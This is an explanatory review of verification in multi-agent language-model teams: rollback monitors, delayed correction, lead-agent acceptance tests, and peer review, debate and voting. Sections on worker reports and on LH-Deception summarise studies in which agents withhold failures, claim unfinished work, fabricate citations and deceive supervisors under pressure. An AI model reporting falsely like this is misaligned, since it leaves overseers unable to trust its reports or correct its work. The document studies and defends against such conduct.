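2. The agent produces its output and the next agent starts work. In parallel, a monitor reads the output and reports whether it contains an error, how confident it is, what caused the error and what a new attempt should do differently.
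3. If the monitor's confidence is high enough, COCO restores the checkpoint and adds a *diagnostic patch* to the instructions. The patch contains the diagnosis, the advice and the failed output as an example to avoid.
4. The agent reasons through the problem again and produces a new output, which COCO sends to the agents downstream.

COCO allows only one correction and doesn't check the new output. This prevents an endless exchange between agent and monitor, but it also leaves wrong corrections in place.

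Liang and colleagues tested COCO on four benchmarks covering arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, short programs and sentence writing. The table shows the mean score across all four, and the score and average latency on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with large numbers.

| System | Mean score | GSM-Hard score | GSM-Hard latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0.685 | 0.681 | Not reported |
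| Qwen3-8B team | 0.699 | 0.640 | 15.6 seconds |
| Team with Llama-3.1-8B monitor | 0.744 | 0.699 | 15.0 seconds |
| Team with Qwen3-8B monitor | 0.742 | 0.688 | 22.7 seconds |

COCO raised the team's mean score by about 4.5 points with either monitor, so these results give little reason to prefer a monitor from another model family. The gains came mainly from arithmetic and programming. On GSM-Hard, the team without COCO did worse than a single Qwen3-8B, and about 4 of the 6 points COCO added with the Llama monitor only made up for that loss.

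The diagnosis itself may not contribute much. Liang and colleagues tested COCO with parts switched off. Without reflection on the diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning, it averaged 0.690 on the arithmetic and programming benchmarks. Adding step-by-step reasoning alone raised the average to 0.715, and adding both raised it to 0.722. Adding reflection alone lowered it to 0.683, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the failed output confusing the agent.

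The COCO paper claims that the system's overhead is constant however long the workflow is. A sound step never waits for the monitor, and each correction takes only one attempt. But the paper also acknowledges that the workflow has to wait at the end for the monitors to finish, and that after an error COCO restarts from the faulty agent while the original workflow continues. Everything downstream of the error may then run twice.

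This waste grows with the length of the run. If an alarm is equally likely at any step of a 40-step run, COCO repeats about 20 steps per alarm on average. If false alarms occurred at 5% of steps, the run would have about two, and COCO would repeat about 40 steps, the length of the whole run. At the same rate, it would repeat less than one step on average in a five-step workflow. If COCO stopped the original workflow at the alarm, the waste would depend on the monitor's delay, not on the length of the run.

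The latency figures are inconclusive because the benchmarks are short tasks. Even on these, the Qwen monitor increased latency by 46%, which Liang and colleagues attribute to redundant processing when the agents and the monitor use the same model. The team with the Llama monitor was slightly faster than the team with no monitor, despite having more work to do, so differences of this size probably reflect how the servers were set up.

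### When rollback does harm

COCO's rollbacks raised scores, but those of Vasudev and colleagues mostly lowered them. Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference between helpful and harmful interventions with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful tasks that it spoils. The success rate changes by

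pr − (1 − p)d

so intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, an agent based on Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes, which puts the threshold at 82%. The formula therefore predicted a gain, and on the full set of tasks the best version of the monitor raised success by 2.8 points. An agent that already succeeds half the time would have lost a great deal at the same rates.

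On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, interventions did harm only in an agent's first two steps, when it would otherwise have answered correctly straight away. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend not intervening in those steps. This is compatible with Ro and colleagues' advice to check the first part of a workflow, because they check an agent's finished output, while Vasudev and colleagues interrupt an agent that is still working.

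### When late corrections overshoot

Even a verifier that is always right can do harm if its corrections are strong and late. Itkin (2026) analyses this in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using a model in which each agent's belief is a number. In every round, agents move toward their neighbours' beliefs, and a verifier pushes them toward the truth by an amount that depends on how wrong they were some rounds earlier. Faulty agents can add a constant pull away from the truth.

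For a single agent with no neighbours, the model reduces to

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − βeₜ₋δ

where eₜ is the agent's error in round t, β is the strength of the correction and δ is the delay in rounds. Suppose an agent's estimate has been 10 too high for several rounds, and corrections arrive two rounds late. The table shows the error when the verifier tries to remove all of it at once (β = 1) and when it removes 30% per round (β = 0.3).

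| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 30% correction | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | −1.1 | −2.3 | −2.6 | −2.3 | −1.6 |

The full correction removes the error in round 1. But the verifier is still responding to the old error in rounds 2 and 3, so it pushes the estimate far below the true value. It then overcorrects in the other direction, and the swings grow. The weaker correction overshoots a little and then settles.

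The error decays only if β is below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)). This limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.618 with two and 0.285 with five. A slower verifier therefore has to make weaker corrections. In the full model, discussion without delay with agents that are already correct raises the limit. If the verifier and the messages between agents are both two rounds late, the combined strength of the verifier's corrections and the other agents' influence has to stay below 0.618.

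Itkin also asks where to place a limited number of *correctors*, which are nodes in the network where verified evidence pulls beliefs toward the truth. The proposed method adds them one at a time, each where it most reduces a measure of how much the agents' beliefs would vary under random disturbances. This achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction.

In an example with three groups of five agents joined in a chain, eight correctors reduced the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement reduced it to 2.5 on average, while choosing the agents with the most connections reduced it only to 2.9. However, the guarantee applies only to this measure, not to the agents' actual errors, and Itkin gives an example in which the best placement for one is not the best for the other. Nobody has tested the method on language models.

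The evidence for oscillation in real teams is also limited. In a simulation with a more realistic verifier, instability began within 2% of the predicted limit. Itkin then ran six language models on eight numerical questions, using code to calculate a correction of half the error and prompting the agents to follow it. When the correction was five rounds late, estimates swung clearly to both sides of the truth in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, compared with at most 4% when correction was immediate. The delay significantly increased the variation in estimates for five of the six models. Because the experiment imposed the correction rule, it shows that agents can pass on a delayed signal, but not that ordinary verification behaves this way.

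A more natural test used 400 factual questions, with a language model as the verifier and four fixed wrong answers among the agents' peers. It did not establish whether a five-round delay increases or decreases the variation in errors, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

The risk of overshooting is probably greatest for quantities that agents adjust gradually, such as a forecast or a share of the budget. Correcting a year from 2019 to 2021 can't overshoot in the same way. A developer can reduce the risk by having the checker look at the current state before it acts on an old verdict, since the agent may already have corrected the error.

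## Having a lead agent check its workers

A lead agent knows what it asked for and why, and it has the authority to have a part redone. But it relies on its workers' reports, can delay the whole team, and may be working from a mistaken plan.

### From assignment to acceptance

For the solar team, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The planner divides the question. The searcher will find the subsidy's dates and the yearly installation figures, and the coder will compare installations before and after the subsidy ended.
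2. The planner writes acceptance criteria before the work starts. For example, each date must come with a link to a page and the sentence that states it.
3. The workers return their results, and the planner compares each one with its criteria. A report that gives 2019 without a quotation fails.
4. The planner compares the results with each other. If installations were still rising steeply in 2020, an end date of 2019 looks doubtful.
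5. The planner accepts each result, returns it with a reason, or gives the task to another worker.

The last step needs a limit, so the orchestrator in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) retries a subtask a fixed number of times and then marks the case as failed. This orchestrator can be ordinary code because the order of the subtasks never changes. Research is less predictable, so the orchestrator in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) decides what to do next based on the workers' reports. It can assign another search or a verification task when a report reveals a gap or a disputed claim.

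*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) points out that orchestrators for coding agents typically check only whether an agent followed the protocol and declared itself finished, not whether its output is correct.

### What the lead sees in Cursor's system

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, ran hundreds of agents at a time for a week to build a web browser. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Wilson Lin, describes the system that coordinated them. A root planner divides the project into tasks and can hand a whole area to a subplanner, which divides it further. Workers carry out the tasks, each on its own copy of the code. The root planner writes no code and isn't told which worker has taken a task.

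When a worker finishes, the planner that requested the task receives one written handoff. It covers what the worker did, what it found, any concerns, and any departures from the task. The planner can also fetch the latest version of the code, so it sees the worker's account and the product, but not the steps in between. This puts it in a strong position to check software, because agents can compile and test the product. The work sent to the solar planner is harder to check, because a date in a report looks the same whether or not the searcher read the page correctly.

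In Wilson Lin's description, the planner reads the handoff and can issue further tasks while other agents keep working. Lin describes no step at which the planner formally accepts a piece of work, so the check runs in parallel with the work.

Cursor first tried a team of equal agents that chose their tasks through a shared file. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin reports that these agents preferred small, safe changes and none took responsibility for hard problems. Dividing the agents into planners and workers solved most of the coordination problems. The account is Cursor's own and gives no error rates for the planners' checks, but it supports the argument that one agent should be responsible for the whole result.

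### Acceptance tests written by the planner

A planner can also write tests for another component to run. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, whose planner writes tests for each subtask as it makes the plan. Some are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a language model. If any test fails, the worker is given the reason and tries again, up to three attempts by default. If the last attempt also fails, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts again.

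One of their examples asks whether any number x fails to solve this equation for every value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

In one problem, a worker had to find the values of x that cannot solve an equation, whatever the value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2, so the worker gave both. But the numerator is also zero at −2, and −2 solves the equation for every a. A generic verifier that saw only the context of that step approved the wrong answer. VeriMAP's planner had supplied context from an earlier step and written a Python test, which rejected −2, and the worker then corrected its answer.

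The table compares the planner's tests with the generic verifier, whose only criterion was the subtask's instruction. GPT-4.1 did the planning and GPT-4o-mini did the work. The figures appear to be percentages of all tasks.

| Benchmark | Planner's tests: wrong work passed | Planner's tests: correct work rejected | Generic verifier: wrong work passed | Generic verifier: correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
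| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 21.2 | 4.8 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.1 | 18.6 | 13.5 | 0.7 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 23.0 | 21.6 | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.4 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 1.8 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 55.4 | 1.0 | 65.4 | 1.4 |

On BigCodeBench-Hard, the team with the generic verifier solved 28.4% of the tasks, so the verifier must have approved every wrong program. The planner's tests approved far fewer wrong programs, but the VeriMAP team solved only 41% of the tasks, which means its tests rejected at least half of the correct programs.

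On the news questions, most of the planner's tests were written instructions for a language model, and they passed slightly more wrong answers than the generic verifier did. This benchmark is the closest of the five to the solar team's research, so a developer shouldn't expect written instructions alone to catch a false date.

### What reports leave out

A lead agent that reads only its workers' reports depends on them to describe their own failures. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks with obstacles in the environment. All the agents commonly withheld failures and claimed work they had not done. In a case from *DecepEval* (2026), tool failures prevented an agent from confirming that a login credential had been revoked. The agent recognised this but still reported the revocation as complete.

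The remedy is for workers to attach their evidence. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that handoffs include references the recipient can open, and that work be accepted on evidence suited to the task, not only on a worker's message that it has finished. The lead also needs tools to open the evidence. The lead agent in *Agents that Matter* (2026), for example, can read all the workers' findings but has no search tool. For the solar team, ordinary code could check that the quoted sentence appears on the page and contains the reported year, which would catch the false date using almost no tokens.

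### A supervisor with changing trust

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a worker that reports to a supervisor throughout a long project. The worker, called the performer, carries out 14 consulting tasks for a start-up, each building on earlier ones. The supervisor accepts each piece of work or returns it with feedback, and allows at most three attempts per task. The task list is fixed, so the supervisor does less than a full lead agent. About half the tasks come with an event that adds pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw their money unless a report is ready in two weeks.

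The supervisor, which ran on GPT-5-mini, kept three scores from −1 to 1: trust in the performer's honesty, satisfaction with the current work, and comfort with the working relationship. All three started at zero and changed after each attempt. The supervisor accepted the work once satisfaction reached 0.2. It stored the last seven exchanges word for word and earlier ones as summaries.

After the run, a separate auditor based on GPT-5 reads the full record of the exchange and judges every attempt. It looks for invented information, concealment and deliberate vagueness, and counts them as deception only if an intent to mislead is plausible. Its verdicts on 155 attempts agreed fairly well with those of human experts (κ = 0.73). The table gives averages over 20 runs per model.

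| Performer | Attempts judged deceptive | Supervisor's trust | Supervisor's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4 | 29.7% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | 31.3% | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.5% | −0.21 | 0.16 |
| o3 | 41.4% | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.3% | −0.27 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | −0.75 | −0.18 |
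| DeepSeek R1 | 65.2% | −0.68 | −0.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.3% | −0.90 | −0.43 |

The supervisor generally had less trust in models that deceived more, so it evidently noticed a good deal of the deception. Xu, Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of the deceptive attempts it caught, but judging by the scores, it seems to have missed many. o3 earned the second-highest trust although the auditor judged 41% of its attempts deceptive. The auditor judged 76% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts deceptive, yet that model's average satisfaction score was above the level at which the supervisor accepts work.

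In one run, Qwen3-235B cited documents from earlier tasks without saying where they came from. The supervisor praised the work and approved it. In the next task, the model gave a figure of 33% for one cause of lost customers and cited a document that contains no such figure.

The supervisor also didn't always stop the problems it noticed. It twice told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify documents from earlier rounds. The model wrote at one point that it had "internalized" the requirements for tracing its sources, but it kept citing documents the same way. A lead that keeps returning work for the same fault probably needs to reassign the work or have code enforce the rule.

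Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tested an auditor that saw only the step after each event. Across four models, it found deception in an average of 7 percentage points fewer attempts than the auditor with the full history. This further supports reviewing the whole trace at the end.

Pressure also affected how often the models deceived. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 21% of attempts after low-pressure events and 48% after critical ones, although GPT-4o's rate peaked one level below critical. A lead agent may get more honest reports if its instructions allow a worker to say it couldn't finish. All the performer models date from 2025 or earlier and had no tools, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

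### When everything passes through one agent

Cursor found bottlenecks in two versions of its system. In one, a single lead had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the project was finished. It stopped agents for no clear reason, did work itself and declared success too early. Wilson Lin concludes that it had too many roles. The other version had an "integrator" that controlled the quality of everything the workers produced. A single integrator held up the work of hundreds of workers, so Cursor removed it.

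Cursor also tried requiring every change to be completely correct. A single typo could then halt the whole system, as many agents rushed to fix it. The final design tolerates a small, steady rate of errors, and Wilson Lin suggests a clean-up pass before release. This suits software, where a broken build soon attracts attention. But a false date in a report breaks nothing and may go unnoticed, so the solar planner should still make the coder wait for the few facts that everything else depends on.

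Another remedy is to add layers, as Cursor did with subplanners, so that each lead reads fewer reports. But each layer can lose information. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates how much. In this model, a summary keeps a single finding with probability C, and an agent understands its instructions with probability μ. Each extra layer multiplies the number of findings that reach the top by

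C × μ = 0.571 × 0.939 = 0.536

Two layers therefore deliver 54% of the findings that a single agent would keep, and three deliver 29%. The estimate of C comes from 550 searches that returned one result, with the result counted as kept if the agent mentioned it in its next turn. This method probably exaggerates the loss, because an agent that ignores an irrelevant search result hasn't lost a finding. In the model, layers also help because the top agent reads fewer items and so takes in fewer errors.

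Repeated summarising is especially damaging. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), agents tried to work out the hidden rules of 56 small simulated worlds. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. By the end, the chain of agents had learned only about as much as the single agent had after four rounds.

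When Liu let each writer read the full record of all earlier rounds, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was greatest, at least with stronger models, even though the notes stayed the same length. Those agents worked one after another rather than as a lead with workers, but the result suggests that a branch lead should write its report from the workers' original results instead of their summaries.

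### Nine votes in three branches

Even a perfectly accurate summary can change the answer. Suppose nine workers in three branches vote on whether the solar subsidy ended in 2019 or 2021, and each branch has a lead that reports to the planner.

| | Branch A | Branch B | Branch C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for 2019 (wrong) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Votes for 2021 (right) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Branch verdict | 2019 | 2019 | 2021 | 2019, by 2 to 1 |

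If each lead reports only its branch's verdict to the planner, the wrong year wins with four of the nine votes. If the leads report their vote counts, the planner can add them and see that 2021 has the majority.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, examined all 512 ways nine workers can vote on a yes-or-no question. Sending the planner only each branch's verdict, without the vote counts, changes the result in 54 of them. All 54 follow the pattern in the table, with three choices for the unanimous branch, three for the dissenter in each of the other two, and two possible answers (3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54). If each worker is independently wrong 20% of the time, the final answer is wrong in 3.02% of cases when branches send only verdicts and 1.96% when they send counts. Either way, the planner receives three messages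 instead of nine.

Vote counts preserve the majority answer, but they don't show whether the workers relied on the same evidence. If all five votes for 2021 came from one web page, they amount to little more than one vote. Branch leads should therefore report the workers' sources along with the counts.

### Which votes to check

A planner that can't verify every answer might check only those on which the workers' vote is close. Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculated when this works better than checking the same share of answers at random. In their model, each of nine workers is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, a shared failure, such as a misleading source, makes every worker much more likely to be wrong. Whenever the verifier checks a case, it replaces the majority's answer with its own, which is wrong 2% of the time. Votes of 5 to 4 and 6 to 3 count as close, and they make up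 about a quarter of all cases.

The table shows the percentage of final answers that are wrong.

| Worker error during a shared failure | No checks | Close votes checked | Random votes checked | Most valuable checks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57 | 7.93 | 9.06 | 7.93 |
| 90% | 11.75 | 9.98 | 9.41 | 6.73 |

Checking only close votes is better than random checking in the first case but worse in the second. It does worse there because a very misleading source often convinces all nine workers, and unanimous answers are never checked. Unanimous answers are wrong 10% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second.

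The last column shows the best result possible from vote margins alone, which in the second case means checking unanimous votes first. Achieving this result requires knowing how often votes at each margin are wrong. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest estimating this from a sample of cases with known answers, taken across all vote margins.

The verifier also needs its own evidence. If, during a shared failure, workers are wrong 80% of the time and the verifier is always wrong, checking everything makes the overall error rate 11.80%, slightly higher than with no checks.

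These figures come from calculations on synthetic votes, not from tests of language models. The calculations also assume yes-or-no answers, checks of equal cost, and workers whose errors are independent apart from the shared failure. They show that agreement can be misleading, but a developer would need to measure real votes before basing a checking rule on these results.

### When the plan is wrong

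A lead can cause a shared failure by giving every worker the same mistaken instruction. Cursor's agents followed their instructions to the end when building their first simple browser, but its architecture couldn't grow into that of a full browser. Wilson Lin blames the original specification.

Written acceptance tests don't solve this problem, because they come from the same plan. Suppose the solar planner interprets the user's question as whether installations rose while the subsidy was in force. A report that shows a rise would pass every test, even if installations were rising just as fast in countries without a subsidy. Xu, Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that weaker planners may write poor tests as well as poor plans.

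A better remedy is a reviewer that doesn't depend on the plan. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin describes how Cursor gave some reviewers a worker's full transcript, others only its output, and others only the code, and also tried reviewers based on different models. No single type of reviewer caught everything, and Lin suspects that combining them helped a lot to maintain quality. But Cursor's new system differed from the old one in many other ways, so its better results don't show how much the reviews contributed.

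For the solar team, the developer could give a reviewer only the user's question and the draft answer, and ask whether the draft answers the question. That would add an external monitor to the planner's own checks.

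## Having agents check one another

When peer agents check each other, the team doesn't depend on a single lead, and each checker has detailed context on its own part of the task. The main weakness is that agents often make the same mistakes or adopt one another's, so their agreement can be poor evidence that an answer is right.

### Review, debate and voting

Suppose the solar team wants to check the year in which the subsidy ended. In a *review*, one agent examines another's work:

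1. The searcher sends the coder the year and the page it came from.
2. The coder compares them and either approves the year or returns an objection with reasons.
3. The searcher corrects the year or defends it, and the coder looks again.
4. If they still disagree after a fixed number of attempts, the planner decides.

Wibowo and Polyzos warn that critique loops without such a limit can reinforce a bias, and that weaker models tend to write poor critiques or fail to act on good ones.

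In a *debate*, several agents answer the same question:

1. Each agent answers alone.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons, then keeps or changes its own answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, and the majority answer wins.

*ARLArena* (2026) describes a debate among an odd number of agents that ends as soon as more than half of them give the same answer.

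In a *vote*, each agent answers alone and ordinary code picks the most common answer. The voters can be several runs of one model, whose answers can vary from run to run. Researchers call this version *self-consistency*.

| | Review by one colleague | One exchange in a debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees what | The reviewer sees the author's work and any attached evidence | Every agent sees all the other answers | No agent sees another's answer |
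| What settles a disagreement | The reviewer's approval, or a third party | A majority vote after the last round | A majority vote |
| Messages for n agents | 2n | n(n − 1) | n |
| Messages for 3 agents | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Messages for 10 agents | 20 | 90 | 10 |

The review column assumes one submission and one verdict per agent. The debate column counts a message once for each agent that reads it. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) notes that debates can quickly reach hundreds of model calls. A developer can reduce how much the agents read by showing each one only some of the other answers, or by having one agent combine them all.

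### Why independence matters

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases and all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2%. They therefore agree in 52.0% of cases, and a unanimous answer is wrong 0.8 ÷ 52.0 = 1.5% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from a shared bad source, which misleads all three agents in 10% of cases. Each agent's other errors make up another 10% of all cases and must fall in the remaining 90%, so its error rate there is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one in nine. The chances of agreement become:

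- all three wrong: 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%
- all three right: 0.9 × (8/9)³ = 63.2%

The agents now agree in 73.3% of cases and agree on a wrong answer in 10.1%, so a unanimous answer is wrong 14% of the time. They agree more often than before, but a unanimous answer is only slightly more reliable than one agent's answer. The error rate of a majority vote rises much less, from 10.4% to 13.1%, so a developer who measures only the vote's accuracy could overlook the problem.

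Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to express how many independent voters a group of n is worth:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always err together. In the example with a shared source, ρ is 0.44, so the three agents are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

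### How often models share errors

Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

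Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, which make accurate judges appear to be wrong on the same pairs. If the key were wrong for 3% of pairs, judges with independent error rates of 5% would appear to be right 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but such mistakes matter more when the judges are seldom wrong.

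Earlier studies found the same pattern on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their unanimous verdicts were right in 290 of 319 cases (90.9%), while unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagree on many of the questions, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct.

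*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, so shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve.

### Debate compared with voting

A debate among three agents over three rounds produces nine answers, so a fair test compares it with a vote on nine separate answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made this comparison with 23 open models. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) set a harder test for voting by comparing several kinds of debate among five agents with a vote on only their five first answers.

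Results from two other studies favour debate. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods at similar estimated computing time. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested them on extracting product attributes, with ten calls to GPT-4o for each method. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Study and model | Single answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
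| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B | 64.3 | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| *MADIAVE*, GPT-4o | 85.7 | 87.9 | 86.7 |

Choi and colleagues' figures are for the best of nine debate set-ups, and voting still beat it. In the two studies where debate won, the result depended on the set-up. Wunderlich and colleagues got their best debate result, a lead of 13 questions in 1,000, with four agents and two rounds. In *MADIAVE*, two agents did best over five rounds, while five agents over two rounds scored 86.2%, slightly below the vote. A developer who can't test several set-ups has little reason to expect debate to beat voting.

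Debate also uses more tokens and takes longer. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, agents wrote about the same number of tokens in debate as when answering independently, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the agents had to read each other's answers. It also took 1.6 times as long. Agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%, so the discussion did correct errors, but extra independent answers achieved as much with fewer tokens and in less time. Nearly all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange, which is a good reason to stop there.

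Long debates can also fail because the transcript fills a model's context window. When this happened to some models, the agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, this made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting, but the gap almost disappeared when Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected tests with more room.

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why discussion adds so little. In their model, an agent keeps a tally for each possible answer and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to its tally. After each round, the agent adds one point to the matching tally for every answer it has read. If the agents give the right answer 60% of the time, then on average 60% of the answers they read are right, and their average belief in the right answer stays at 60%. The model leaves out the reasons agents give for their answers, so it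 can't rule out gains from a good argument.

These studies mostly tested small or older models on questions with short answers, and their results may not hold for long tasks. Voting also works only when code can count the answers. The solar team can vote on a year, but a review is more practical for a page of prose.

### Yielding to colleagues

Agents that start out independent may not stay independent once they talk to one another. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, asked 23 open models questions, then asked again after telling them what other models had supposedly answered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the models changed to their peers' wrong answer.

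| What the model read | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Short factual answers (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11 | 37 | 43 |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15 | 46 | 55 |
| Four wrong peers | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| Four wrong peers who say they are certain | 19 | 48 | 58 |
| Four wrong peers who give a short reason | 25 | 55 | 74 |

When the answer to a factual question was a date, four wrong peers overturned 74% of correct answers. This is worrying for the solar team, whose searcher gets a date wrong. Lucky guesses explain part of the effect on the multiple-choice questions, since a model that guessed has little basis for keeping its answer. But when Hussain and Nielbo counted only correct answers that the model had kept after facing one wrong peer, four wrong peers still overturned 15% of them in general knowledge and 34% in science.

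Peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) found that agents switch most often when they are unsure of themselves and their peer seems confident, but it measured a peer's confidence mainly by the probability that the agent itself had given to the peer's answer. Its result therefore shows that agents yield to answers they already find plausible, which doesn't conflict with the effect of claimed certainty. Expertise labels had a smaller effect. Agents switched 55% of the time when the peer was labelled an expert in the field and 48% of the time when it was labelled an expert in something else.

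Models also yield more on tasks they find difficult. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models that could reliably solve the tasks conformed 10% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure.

Yielding is useful when the peers are right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small models and found that unanimous wrong peers did more harm than unanimous correct peers did good. Compared with a divided group, wrong peers raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 16% to 63%, while correct peers raised the share of wrong answers that models fixed only from 33% to 52%. This pattern did not hold for the larger models in Hussain and Nielbo's study. On general knowledge, unanimous correct peers fixed 60% of wrong answers, while unanimous wrong peers overturned 23% of correct ones.

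Agents' statements of agreement can also be misleading. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees that included GPT-5.6 models debate questions of opinion. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when they were told to be hostile. Yet over 90% of their final choices matched their first ones. A developer should therefore record each agent's answer separately from its comments on other agents' answers.

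### Making agreement more reliable

Telling agents to stand firm doesn't solve the problem. With the strongest published instruction that Hussain and Nielbo tested, models kept 8 percentage points more of their correct answers on general knowledge but accepted 15 points fewer corrections. Other remedies are meant to give agents better grounds for deciding whether to change an answer.

The first way to make the checks more independent is to use different models. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, weaker models shared few errors with the leading ones. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the larger panel did better,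 at 71.3% to 68.0%. Adding more independent judges therefore helps only if they are accurate enough. Ferreira and colleagues found that debates between different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% when all the agents used one model. But a vote among the same mix of models scored about one point higher than debate.

Different models can still read the same misleading page, so agents also need separate sources of evidence. For the solar team, one agent could look for the law that ended the subsidy, another for the agency's announcement and a third for payment records. Qian cites work in which debate improved a judge's answers when the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed when the debaters had no extra information.

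Agents should also commit to an answer before they discuss it, so that the team has a record of what each agent thought independently. Code can then count the first answers and require evidence for any change. Committing first doesn't by itself keep agents from yielding, since the models tested by Qu and colleagues could see their own first answers and still abandoned many of them. But the record can be valuable. In some tests of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, and the final vote often discarded a correct answer that one of them had given.

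The most dependable remedy is a test that doesn't rely on opinion, such as running a program or recalculating a total. Hussain and Nielbo found that step-by-step reasoning helped models resist wrong peers and accept correct ones, but only in subjects such as mathematics, where they could work out the answer themselves. They expect tools to help more widely but haven't tested this.

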